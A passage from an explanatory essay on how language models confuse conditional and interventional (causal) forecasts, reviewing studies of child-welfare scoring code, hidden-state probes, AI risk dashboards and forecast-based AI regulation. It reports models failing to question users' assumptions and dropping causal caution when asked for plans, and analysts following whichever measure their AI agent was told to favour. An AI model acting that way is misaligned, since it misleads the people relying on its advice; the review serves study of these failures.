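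The defence is weaker for the other 23 child-welfare responses and for 35 of the 60 healthcare responses, which had no such statement. The prompt also gave the purpose of the score, and the column the user named doesn't serve that purpose. Even when a response includes the statement, a user who runs the code without reading the explanation would get the wrong ranking. Users might also accept the model's choice. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

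More informative prompts nearly eliminated the mistake. These are the child-welfare results:

| What the prompt added | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 23% |
| Investigating may protect children | 51% | 100% |
| The same, with "high risk" defined as risk without an investigation | 68% | 100% |
| The target in potential-outcome notation, and the first assumption | 93% | 100% |
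| An instruction to use only uninvestigated families, and the reason | 99% | 100% |

The hint in the second row comes close to describing the solution. It warns that outcomes may depend on the county's decision, allows the code to use that decision in training, and specifies that the finished score must not require it as an input. Zhang and Coston conclude that describing the practical setting appears to be enough for newer models, but this hint does more than that. The results show that newer models can handle the problem once someone points it out, but not that they would notice it in an ordinary request.

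The older models' 51% averages two very different groups. With the same hint, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 succeeded in 89 of 90 responses, while GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 2 of 90. GPT-5 nano went from 0 of 30 with that hint to 30 of 30 with the formal notation, so it could write the code but apparently couldn't work out from a plain description of the problem which quantity to estimate.

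### The same evidence for two questions

A model that always answers one causal question correctly may just be reacting to how the evidence sounds. Kong and Li (2026) guard against this in *Same Evidence, Different Target* by giving the model the same evidence twice and changing only the question.

One of their examples concerns a programme that some schools adopt and others don't. A common way to estimate its effect is to compare how test scores changed in the two groups. This works only if their scores would have moved in parallel without the programme. If sixth-grade mathematics scores followed similar trends in both groups before the programme, that supports the assumption for a study of sixth-grade mathematics. In a study of ninth-grade mathematics, the same statement is still true and still sounds encouraging, but it is evidence about a different outcome from the one being studied.

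The model classifies each piece of evidence as supporting the assumption, counting against it, leaving it unresolved or addressing a different question. It passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. There are 49 pairs, covering nine kinds of check that researchers run on causal studies. Two people labelled them independently, and both agreed with the answer key on both versions of 45 pairs, so the questions are hard but mostly clear.

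Kong and Li were mainly interested in what they could decode from inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, which it uses to produce an answer. Kong and Li trained a simple classifier on 144 separate prompts to predict the correct label from the hidden state, then applied it to the 49 pairs.

| What supplied the answer | Pairs right, out of 49 |
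|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B's own top-scoring answer | 4 |
| A classifier using Qwen2.5's scores for the four options | 8 |
| A classifier using Qwen2.5's hidden state | 21 |
| A classifier using Qwen3 8B's hidden state | 21 |
| A classifier using Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state | 18 |

Qwen2.5's own answers were barely better than chance, since guessing at random among four options would get about three pairs right. But its hidden state held enough information for the classifier to get 21 pairs right. The classifier did equally well on kinds of check that were left out of its training prompts, so it hadn't just learned to recognise familiar examples.

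This doesn't show that Qwen2.5 understood 21 pairs but didn't show it in its answers. The classifier learned from 144 labelled examples, whereas the model was given only short definitions of the four options and had to reply with one letter. Training alone doubled the number of correct pairs from 4 to 8 when the classifier used only the model's scores for those options. Kong and Li also acknowledge that the model may not use the information in a hidden state to produce its answer. Even the best result in the table is below half.

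*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger gap. It tested eight open models on 80 CLadder questions whose correct answers contradict common sense, such as one about a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A classifier reading the models' hidden states was right at least 97% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. The 97% may overstate what the models know, because Clarke and colleagues had found that many CLadder answers can be guessed from surface patterns. Ding and Zhang included checks against the classifier relying on wording, but it reached 97% even on the smallest model, and it is hard to believe that a model with half a billion parameters has nearly perfect causal knowledge.

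Both studies required immediate answers from open models, most of them small. Their results make it plausible that a model can have some relevant knowledge even when it answers wrongly, but they provide little evidence about current frontier models. Kong and Li's prompts also don't fully test whether models notice which question they have been asked, because one of the four options mentions that the evidence might address a different question.

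### When a manager wants a plan

An unprompted warning would be most useful when a model is giving advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) compared how four models discussed the benefits of workplace AI in response to academic and practical requests. In the academic version of one scenario, a think tank produced 30% more reports after adopting AI, and the user asks whether this shows that AI raises productivity. It doesn't, because the think tank's culture or talented staff could explain the increase. In the practical version, a supervisor has ordered a department to adopt AI to raise productivity, and the user wants an implementation plan.

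Each model answered both versions of six scenarios ten times, making 480 responses in all. The prompts were in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.7 rated each response from 0 to 3, and a response counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder, rather than a general remark about being careful. In a second run of the practical prompts, Okumura followed each answer with the sentence "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

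| Cautious responses | Academic | Practical | Practical, after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Okumura interprets this as the models suppressing their caution to be helpful. The fall is very large, but the two versions differ in more than tone. Five of the six practical prompts leave out the statistics. The user who wants the implementation plan never mentions the think tank, and every trial began in a new session, so the model had no dubious evidence to warn about. Okumura left the figures out on purpose, reasoning that repeating them would change the prompt's information as well as its framing, but leaving them out changes the information too.

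In five of the six scenarios, only 1 of 200 responses to the practical prompt was cautious. The sixth scenario's practical prompt mentions a consulting firm where report-writing time fell by 40% after it adopted AI, and asks how to judge whether to do the same. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were cautious in all 30 of their responses to it, as they were in the academic version. Gemini was cautious in 4 of 10.

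Okumura attributes the difference to the question, because "How should we judge this?" prompts reflection in a way that a request for a plan doesn't. That could be right, but the presence of the statistics explains the difference equally well, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. In the only scenario where both versions contain the same evidence, three of the four models showed no loss of caution.

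The 1 in 200 figure is still relevant to how well models give advice. One user asks how to describe the benefits of AI so that an investment committee will approve it, and a good adviser would ask how anyone knows the benefits exist. The models almost never raised this question unprompted, but usually did once a single sentence mentioned causes. Not raising it is a failure to question the user's assumption, which is different from mistaking a correlation for an effect.

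### Knowledge that needs a prompt

Models rarely confuse correlation with effect when asked about the distinction directly, which suggests that they don't simply lack it. *CausalT5k* (2026) gave six models 1,360 cases in which a correlation made a causal claim tempting but the claim was wrong. GPT-5.2 accepted the claim in 3.7% of cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the worst of the six, in 17.3%. These results somewhat overstate the models' ability, because a model that rejected every causal claim would make no mistakes.

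The knowledge can also be shallow. According to *RAudit* (2026), models reviewing a causal argument often said that "other factors" might explain a correlation, but couldn't name the confounder or explain how it would produce the correlation. Such a warning sounds careful but wouldn't help anyone correct the estimate, and it wouldn't have counted as cautious in Okumura's experiment.

Zhang and Coston provide the best evidence that frontier models can learn the distinction and still fail to apply it. GPT-6 Astra explained the problem in nearly every child-welfare response, so it had clearly learned the distinction, and it fixed the code every time it was given any of the hints. The responses to Okumura's follow-up question also suggest this gap, although the drop in caution before that question is hard to interpret. Weaker models may have learned only part of the distinction. GPT-5 nano needed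 formal notation before it reliably chose the right target, and Qwen2.5's hidden state led to the right answers for fewer than half of Kong and Li's pairs.

Models can fail an open-ended causal task for reasons other than failing to apply the distinction. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two kinds of problem. In the first, the question named the comparison to make, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 98% right. In the second, a model could run up to 15 experiments on a failing system, such as a greenhouse, with about 25 controls, and then had to recommend a repair and explain the causes. Claude Opus 5.5 got both right in only 17% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did best, getting both right in 43%.

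That looks like the same gap, but confusion about causes doesn't seem to be the main reason. In some of the systems, a confounder made the correlation suggest the opposite of the correct repair. Opus 5.5 found a working repair in 38% of these, about the same as its 37% across all systems. It failed most often on systems that had two separate causes, needed two controls together, or needed different treatment for different subgroups. When the strongest models failed, they had often tested the right control but missed the right setting or combination. GPT-6 Astra even did worse than Opus 5.5, at 62%, when the question named the comparison.

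## Why would a language model treat an action as evidence?

Language models can often explain the difference between what an action causes and what it reveals, and still answer the wrong question. Their training could lead them to treat actions as evidence, because they learn mainly by predicting text and some also train on forecasting questions. Users could add to the problem by using "if" loosely when they ask for forecasts.

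### Watching an expert and replacing one

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, by predicting each word of a huge body of text from the words before it. It learns a conditional probability, P(next word | earlier words), which belongs to the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model trained only to predict can go wrong once it starts to act. In the paper's example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

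The model does well as long as it only watches. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the prize is there:

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

Now the model takes the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it copies the expert's habits and opens each box half the time. If it picks box 1 and treats that choice like one of the expert's, the formula again gives a probability of 1, although the true probability is 50%. The same would happen if it picked box 2.

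Ortega and colleagues correct this by treating the model's choice as an intervention. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model sees afterwards. With ∝ meaning "is proportional to", the first line is the right belief after watching an expert, and the second is the right belief after acting:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The correction removes P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take this action if θ were true. The model chose its action without information about θ, so the choice is not evidence about θ. The probability it assigns to θ stays at 50% until it looks inside the box.

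The same factor explains the difference between 61% and 6.4% in the AI law example. Congress is 200 times as likely to pass the law after a shock as without one (60% against 0.3%), so learning that it passed the law raises the probability of a shock from 2% to 80%. If someone imposes the law whether or not a shock has occurred, the law is not evidence of a shock, and the probability stays at 2%.

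The error can also compound. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five levers, where the best lever paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert to be imitated pulled the best lever 60% of the time. An imitator that treated its own past pulls as evidence about which lever was best settled on a wrong lever in two of three sample runs. An imitator that treated them as interventions was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three.

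The mistake does no harm if the model has all the information the expert had, because the conditional and interventional forecasts then agree.

This argument is about a model's own actions, so it only partly applies when a minister asks about someone else's. When a news report says that Congress passed a law, a model that continues the report should describe a world in which Congress had reasons to pass it. But when someone asks what a law *would do*, people who answer well write about its effects. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating x and do(x) as different symbols, and English can make a similar distinction with words such as "impose". A model could therefore learn to give good interventional forecasts by predicting how knowledgeable people answer such questions.

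The original problem could still affect models that reason before answering, because their earlier words become part of their input. If a model guesses early in its reasoning that only a shock could produce a pause, it might later treat that guess as established.

### Text contains experiments

Much of what people write is about interventions, as in scientific papers, accounts of fixing a broken program, and explanations of why a treatment worked. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan et al., 2023) argues that experimental results are still interventional data when a model only reads about them.

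In the first experiment, an agent learned only by imitating an expert. In each episode, five variables affected one another in a new pattern. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to push one chosen variable as high as possible. During training, variable D never affected variable E. In the hardest tests, changing D was the best way to raise E. The agent discovered this through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than strategies based on correlations.

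This result is compatible with the box example, in which the expert acts on a secret. Here the expert acts on experimental results that the imitator also sees, which is the exception Ortega and colleagues allow for.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The model played a game in which it earned a reward only for picking up the object that was the odd one out in a particular property, which could be colour, shape or texture. It could alter objects to find out which property counted. Its prompt contained four worked examples that covered only two of the properties, and it was tested on the third. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

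A forecaster is in a worse position than either of these learners. The imitation agent had to experiment during the test because watching wasn't enough, but nobody can try out a national pause on AI training before advising on it. In another experiment, more relevant to forecasting, Lampinen and colleagues trained agents on objects that were unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agents couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape. The history of legislation is confounded too, and explanations written by economists and historians could help a model in the same way.

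### The "causal parrots" debate

Under Pearl's hierarchy, observational data can't settle causal questions without causal assumptions, no matter how much there is. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) points out that text can state those assumptions, so the hierarchy doesn't rule out learning about causes from text. For example, someone could work out the effect of altitude on temperature from thousands of measurements, or read about it on Wikipedia.

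One conjecture is that models get causal questions right only by repeating causal facts from their training text. Such a "causal parrot" could still give good advice wherever somebody had already written down the right answer. It would be least reliable on untried actions, such as an AI pause.

Zečević and colleagues' tests weaken the strict version of the conjecture. In some questions, they linked made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg in causal chains and asked what caused what. GPT-4 answered all six correctly, up from none for GPT-3. No training text could have contained those facts. They warn that GPT-4 may have trained on two of their other question sets, but they don't flag this one. GPT-5.5's score of 94% on CLadder questions with made-up words also weakens the strict version.

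But the prompts in all these questions specify what causes what. The conjecture is harder to dismiss when a model has to supply the causes itself, because it may recall them from its training data. Newer models may have succeeded with the famous job-training data this way. To prove the conjecture, researchers would have to trace the answers to the training data, which Zečević and colleagues consider practically infeasible.

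Later papers disagree. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that predicting words in order teaches models mainly to recall common causal facts, because sentences often mention an effect before its cause. This argument is weak on its own, since words like "because" show which event is the cause whatever the order. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues the opposite, that patterns in scientific writing track real causes because the writers understood them. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can answer counterfactual questions from examples in a prompt, and that the diversity of the training data was one of the main influences on their performance.

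*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) emphasises that a model needs information about how common things are, as well as about their causes. Suppose a model has the right causal diagram for the AI law but assigns shocks a 20% chance instead of 2%. Its interventional forecast of damage would be 19% instead of 6.4% with the law, and 21% instead of 8% without it. Both forecasts would be too high, but they would still correctly show that the law helps. Someone who saw only one of them could mistake this error for confusion.

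### A direct test in small models

If models treat actions as evidence because their training data contains too few interventions, adding more should help. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on invented worlds. In the test worlds, a hidden confounder makes X and Y negatively correlated, even though raising X raises Y. The model receives four records from a world and must predict Y for several imposed values of X. The questions use do() notation, so they are unambiguous.

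Xun increased the share of interventional training examples in steps from zero to 100%. When the prompt contained only observational records, this didn't make the models better at predicting the direction of the effect. They predicted larger effects but still tended to get the direction wrong.

The records in the prompt made much more difference. Xun trained separate models for different kinds of prompt, all with 100% interventional examples, and tested each on the same 50 worlds:

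| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Half observational, half interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Xun then deleted the observational records from the test prompts for the model trained on mixed prompts. The model got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. When Xun instead kept the observational records and doubled the interventional ones, the model got it right in 4 of 8. Xun concludes that the capability is in the model's weights, but the context determines whether the model uses it.

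The models' answers in the first row of the table may have been sensible guesses. Observational records can't reveal the effect when there is a hidden confounder, so copying the direction of the correlation was reasonable if it was usually a fair guide in the training worlds. Xun deliberately chose test worlds where the correlation misleads. The answers in the second row are harder to justify, because those models had interventional evidence and often contradicted it.

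These models have only about 25 million parameters, and they read rows of numbers instead of text. A version with 0.93 billion parameters was also wrong more often with mixed records than with interventional ones (32% versus 6%). Nobody knows whether frontier models behave this way. If they do, AI forecasters that search the web could be especially prone to this error, because the news reports they collect are mostly observational evidence.

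### What forecasting practice rewards

Some AI forecasters get extra training on questions about real events, with rewards based on what happened. These rewards can't test forecasts of what a law would do, so training on conditional questions could make a model very good at estimating P(Y | X) and inclined to give that estimate even when asked about the effect of X.

However, published training sets don't seem to include conditional questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn news articles into 52,183 training questions. Their sample question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. They told the model to write "who", "what", "when" and "where" questions about events that had already happened, and their instructions don't mention conditions. Two other papers describe their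 training questions without singling out conditional ones. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a forecaster trained on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with a reward based on the Brier score. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and its rival Kalshi, plus some the researchers made themselves.

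In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose training on counterfactual events to stop models from answering from memory, not to teach them about the effects of actions.

So the simple form of this explanation has little support, although companies may not publish everything they do in training. Lack of practice could instead help explain why models did badly on the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional questions.

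Training on ordinary forecasting questions might still encourage models to treat actions as evidence. A forecaster who learns that a company has hired bankruptcy lawyers should raise the probability of bankruptcy, even if the lawyers do nothing to cause it. News reports often describe informative actions like this, and training rewards models for treating them as evidence. But forecasting training can't be the whole explanation, because the general-purpose models that wrote code for child-welfare scores made a related mistake when nobody had asked them for a forecast.

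### Two meanings of "if"

Grammar sometimes shows which kind of "if" a speaker means. "If Congress passed a pause last night, there has been a disaster" means that the pause would be evidence of a disaster. "If Congress passed a pause tonight, there would be a disaster" means that the pause would cause one. Someone could reasonably believe the first and find the second absurd. Philosophers call the first kind indicative and the second subjunctive. Forecasting questions tend to use a form that fits both readings, such as "if Congress passes a pause".

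Both readings are legitimate. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) notes that "if A, then B" often means only "B whenever A", which describes a regular correlation. But according to *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), "if" sentences usually also convey that B depends causally on A. One exception is "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", where the pizza is there either way.

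People who write forecasting questions also use conditional forecasts as if they were forecasts of effects. When the research organisation Ought introduced a series of conditional questions on Metaculus, it wrote that every decision "involves an implicit conditional forecast", though it conceded that causality is hard to disentangle. Metaculus presented conditional pairs as a step towards understanding the impact of policy decisions. A model that learns from such text is trained on examples of this confusion.

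Who is supposed to act also matters. FutureSearch notes that when a committee makes the decision, a forecaster quickly starts thinking about what state of the world would lead to it. Opus 5 did the same when asked about a pause enacted by Congress.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations are compatible, and several could be true at once, but they predict different patterns of error:

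| Explanation | When the error should be most common | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Models predict from whatever evidence is in the prompt | The prompt contains misleading correlations, or doesn't say why someone acted | Removing the correlations, or explaining how the action came about |
| Forecasting training rewards reading actions as signs | After that training, compared with the same model before it | Rewarding forecasts of experimental results as well |
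| "If" is ambiguous | The wording fits both readings | Asking explicitly about the effect |
| Models only recall causal facts | Nobody has written about the action's effect | Putting the relevant causal facts in the prompt |

The ambiguity explanation fits the best-known case, since Opus 5 gave a sensible answer to the question FutureSearch literally asked. It also fits the child-welfare results, where every hint brought the newer models to 100%. But even the mildest hint included the point that investigating might protect children, so it gave the models causal information as well as clarifying the question.

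GPT-4o mini's errors as a simulated shopper fit the first explanation in the table better, because nobody had told it why the price was high.

No published experiment appears to separate these explanations in a current frontier model. One could start by asking a model explicitly what would happen if someone imposed a policy and what would happen if no one did, then repeating both questions with news reports in which the policy and the harm occur together. If ambiguous wording is the whole problem, reports that reveal nothing about the policy's effect should hardly change the gap between the two forecasts. If models behave like Xun's, the reports will distort that gap even though the questions are clear. Repeating the test with an invented policy would show how much the model relies on recall. Chandak and colleagues released their trained forecaster, which they built from an open Qwen3 model,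 so anyone could compare the two models to see whether forecasting training makes the error more common.

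## Would the confusion weaken advice on policy and AI safety?

The confusion does harm only if somebody acts on the wrong forecast. The bond trader reacting to a law and the minister deciding whether to pass it can both now consult AI forecasters.

### A dashboard of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of disaster forecasts from four frontier models. At its launch in September, the models were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Their median forecast was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 and a 6% chance by the end of 2050. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

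The models also forecast how the best AI system will score in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability. They then forecast the risks again, assuming a particular score. When each model assumed its own 75th-percentile score, which it gave a 25% chance of being exceeded, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the median forecast from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

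This conditional forecast works well as a warning. If the score in March 2027 is that high, an official should worry more, whether the extra capability is dangerous in itself or only a sign that the whole field is moving fast. But the factor doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the score. A company that held back its best model could lower the score without slowing its research.

The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless suggests a causal use for conditional forecasts. Its project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), presents them as a way to study how "policy interventions shape catastrophic risk", and its white paper includes preliminary forecasts conditional on policy scenarios. These forecasts can help people choose between policies only if the models treat each policy as imposed. A model that simply assumes a policy is in force may also infer what led to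 it, as Opus 5 did with the pause.

For the capability forecasts, the confusion is a smaller problem than the disagreement between the models. Their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 range from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But taking the median of their forecasts helps only when the models err in different directions. If all four infer that a shock led to a policy, the median will contain that error too.

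### Which decisions need which forecast

| Use | Forecast it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an alarm after AI capability jumps | Conditional | Bad news counts whatever its cause |
| Preparing for the world after a pause passes | Conditional | The preparations don't change the chance of a disaster |
| Setting an insurance premium | Conditional | Any sign of risk is useful |
| Passing a law | Interventional | The law should change the risk, not just accompany a change |
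| Approving the release of a model | Interventional | The risk depends on the model, not on what the release reveals |
| Funding a campaign for a treaty | Interventional | The funder pays for the difference that the grant makes |
| Choosing a candidate | Interventional | A vote can't change the conditions that helped the candidate |

Similar insurance decisions can require different forecasts. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government make insurers price the most severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. If AI companies with large safety teams have fewer accidents, an insurer can charge them less even if the teams prevent no accidents themselves and are only a sign of careful management. But if the insurer offers a discount to any company that hires a safety team, it needs to know how many accidents the team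 would prevent.

People have already used language models for the last kind of decision in the table. *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions* had models from 2024 simulate reports of 2025 economic figures under a Harris and a Trump administration, with 500 trials for each model and measure. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Grok projected better results under Harris, while Claude and Gemini refused to answer. A voter would want to know how much of that gap the winner would cause, and how much comes from the economic conditions that each victory would indicate.

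*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's Code of Practice tells developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define these methods, and that experts don't agree on what they are. One candidate is the Bayesian network, a diagram with probabilities attached, like the one for the AI law. It makes assumptions about causes explicit, and forecasters can then use Pearl's rules to predict the effects of interventions from these assumptions. But experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated probabilities for every arrow.

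### Regulation by forecast

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes giving AI forecasts direct legal force. A government or outside agency would build forecasting models and give them read-only access to every frontier lab's code, training runs and research notes. The models would forecast dangerous events up to a year ahead, assuming the lab's current or planned work continues. A high enough forecast risk would trigger a pause. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

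In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI deploys a model called GPT-7 to the general public before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause. Requiring GPT-7 to be a substantial cause excludes disasters it had nothing to do with, but the decision to deploy can still be evidence about how dangerous GPT-7 is.

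Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-7 has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If deployed without safeguards, a dangerous version has a 5% chance of causing the disaster, and a harmless version has none. OpenAI tests the model first, then deploys it without safeguards half the time if it is harmless but only 5% of the time if it is dangerous. Only 1.1% of deployments without safeguards involve a dangerous model, so the conditional forecast is 0.055%. If a regulator took that figure as proof that the tests were unnecessary, and OpenAI deployed GPT-7 without tests or safeguards, the risk would be 0.5%, about nine times as high. The families in the child-welfare records looked safe for a similar reason.

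Abaluck's proposal is unusually resistant to this confusion. Evaluators that can read OpenAI's test results already know most of what a decision to deploy would reveal, so the two forecasts are closer together. The forecasts would be the same if the evaluators knew everything that influenced the decision. Labs could undermine this by hiding information, so Abaluck proposes penalties for doing so, including criminal liability.

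The rule for ending a pause is more vulnerable. The regulator needs to know how risky it would be to resume work now. But if everyone knows that work will resume only after the risk has fallen, a forecast of the risk given resumption covers only futures in which it has fallen. That forecast could therefore be low on the first day of the pause, even if resuming that day would be as dangerous as ever.

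Abaluck concedes that forecasts of what a regulation would change are more relevant to decisions, but expects them to depend heavily on the regulation's details. On this view, a conditional forecast can show that some action is needed, but not which one. That reasoning is sound when continuing on the current path seems intolerable, as in Abaluck's example of a 10% risk of extinction within a year. But a pause is a particular action, and a high risk justifies it only if pausing would lower the risk.

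### When the error is large

Bayes' rule shows how much a condition can move a forecast:

P(Y | X) / P(Y) = P(X | Y) / P(X)

The left side is how many times more likely the disaster is in futures where someone takes the action than in all futures. The right side is how many times more common the action is in futures where the disaster happens than in all futures. In the AI law example, Congress passes the law in 1.5% of all futures and in 11.6% of those with damage. The conditional forecast of damage given the law is therefore 7.7 times the unconditional one, even though the law reduces the risk.

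Rare actions leave the most room for error, because this ratio can be as high as 1 / P(X). For the law, the limit is about 67. When Astral Codex Ten asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, FutureSearch's forecaster gave it a 1% chance, which would make the limit 100, and Preseen's gave it 2.2%, which would make it about 45. An AI capability score has a 50% chance of being above the median forecast by definition, so assuming that it will be can at most double a forecast. The same is true of assuming that a particular candidate wins an evenly matched election.

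The confusion does harm when people adopt a policy because of the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some human forecasters expected warning events to trigger protective mandates before an AI catastrophe could kill 10% of the world's population. The mandates would then be a sign that something had already gone wrong. A policy's rarity does no harm by itself, since a law passed by lottery would be no evidence about the risk.

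In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause on the most advanced AI development, held a workshop where about 20 professional forecasters and experts put numbers on this tendency. They estimated a 30% chance that by 2025 the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance if not.

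Suppose the catastrophe had a 25% chance of happening. Given the workshop's two figures, the chance that it had happened would be 50% in worlds with the limits and 21% in worlds without them. The limits came afterwards, in response, so they could not have caused or prevented the catastrophe. Anyone who took the 29-point gap as their effect would wrongly conclude that the limits made the catastrophe more likely.

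The number of parties matters too. Suppose a shock has a 2% chance of happening, and each of two governments has a 60% chance of signing a treaty after a shock and a 5% chance otherwise. Learning that one has signed raises the probability of a shock to 20%. If the governments decide separately, learning that both have signed raises it to 75%. Real governments also respond to each other, so the second signature would usually be weaker evidence than this. But an agreement among many parties still tends to reveal more about the state of the world than one person's decision.

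The error is small when people act for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If a regulator audits AI companies in alphabetical order, or a lab updates its model every quarter whatever its tests show, the conditional and interventional forecasts will be nearly the same.

In AI safety, the error will often make advice less cautious than it should be. People take protective measures when they see danger, so those measures look less effective than they are, or even harmful. People take risky steps when they believe the danger is low, so those steps look safer than they are. The error can also make a protective law look more effective than it is, if such laws pass mainly under careful governments that also do other useful things.

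### Experts make the same mistake

That reverse bias probably affected the workshop's main recommendation. The participants estimated a 90% chance that AI agents would improve themselves recursively if nobody restricted models from calling their own APIs, the interfaces through which programs use them. With restrictions, the estimate was 67%. Metaculus concluded that raising the chance of such a policy was "potentially a high impact intervention", treating the 23-point gap as the policy's effect.

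Most of that gap may belong to a second policy. The participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027. They gave a 5% chance to having both API restrictions and export controls, which would make it illegal to release powerful models openly. In five of every seven futures with API restrictions, therefore, the export controls are in force as well. With both policies, the participants put the chance of self-improvement at 60%. For these answers to be coherent, the chance with API restrictions alone must be

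(7% × 67% − 5% × 60%) / 2% = 84.5%

That is only 5.5 points below the 90% without restrictions. A minister who could pass only the API restrictions should therefore expect a much smaller benefit than 23 points. The calculation is fragile because each answer is a median from about five or six people. If the chance of both policies were 4% instead of 5%, the result would be 76%. Warning shots could also hide some of the benefit by making restrictions more common in dangerous worlds.

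Some participants may have estimated effects anyway. They put the chance of more than ten leading AI developers in 2030 at 68% with limits on computing power and 51% without, and explained that the limits would stop the top labs from pulling ahead, which is a claim about what the limits cause. So it isn't clear whether the workshop's conditional forecasts measure conditional probabilities or effects, even though the forecasters were people who could have asked which was meant.

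AI forecasters should be compared with advisers like these, not with perfect ones. The workshop gives little reason to think that human experts would avoid the error.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

Policy advice has a further complication, because the forecast can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, analyse such forecasts, which researchers call performative. One of their examples is about Covid-19. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak, and a lower one lets it happen. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast F correct if it matches what happens once someone has made it:

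F = P(Y | do(F))

In the example, a pair of conditional forecasts meets this condition, though no single number does. The chance of an outbreak is 100% without distancing and 0% with it, and both forecasts remain true whatever the policymakers do after reading them. Conditional forecasts help Abaluck's evaluators in the same way, because a forecast of disaster if work continues can remain correct even if it causes a pause.

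Boeken and colleagues also prove when a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist. If we know only the causal diagram, the condition has to block every path that could link the forecast to the outcome. The condition does this if the forecast affects the outcome only by changing the action, and the action and the outcome have no common cause.

The AI law fails that test because shocks cause both the law and the damage. Suppose a published forecast of 61% alarmed Congress enough to raise the chance of it passing the law without a shock from 0.3% to 30%. The law would then be much weaker evidence of a shock, and the chance of damage given the law would fall from 61% to about 8%, so publishing the forecast would have made it wrong. The interventional forecast would still be 6.4%, because it doesn't depend on why Congress passes the law.

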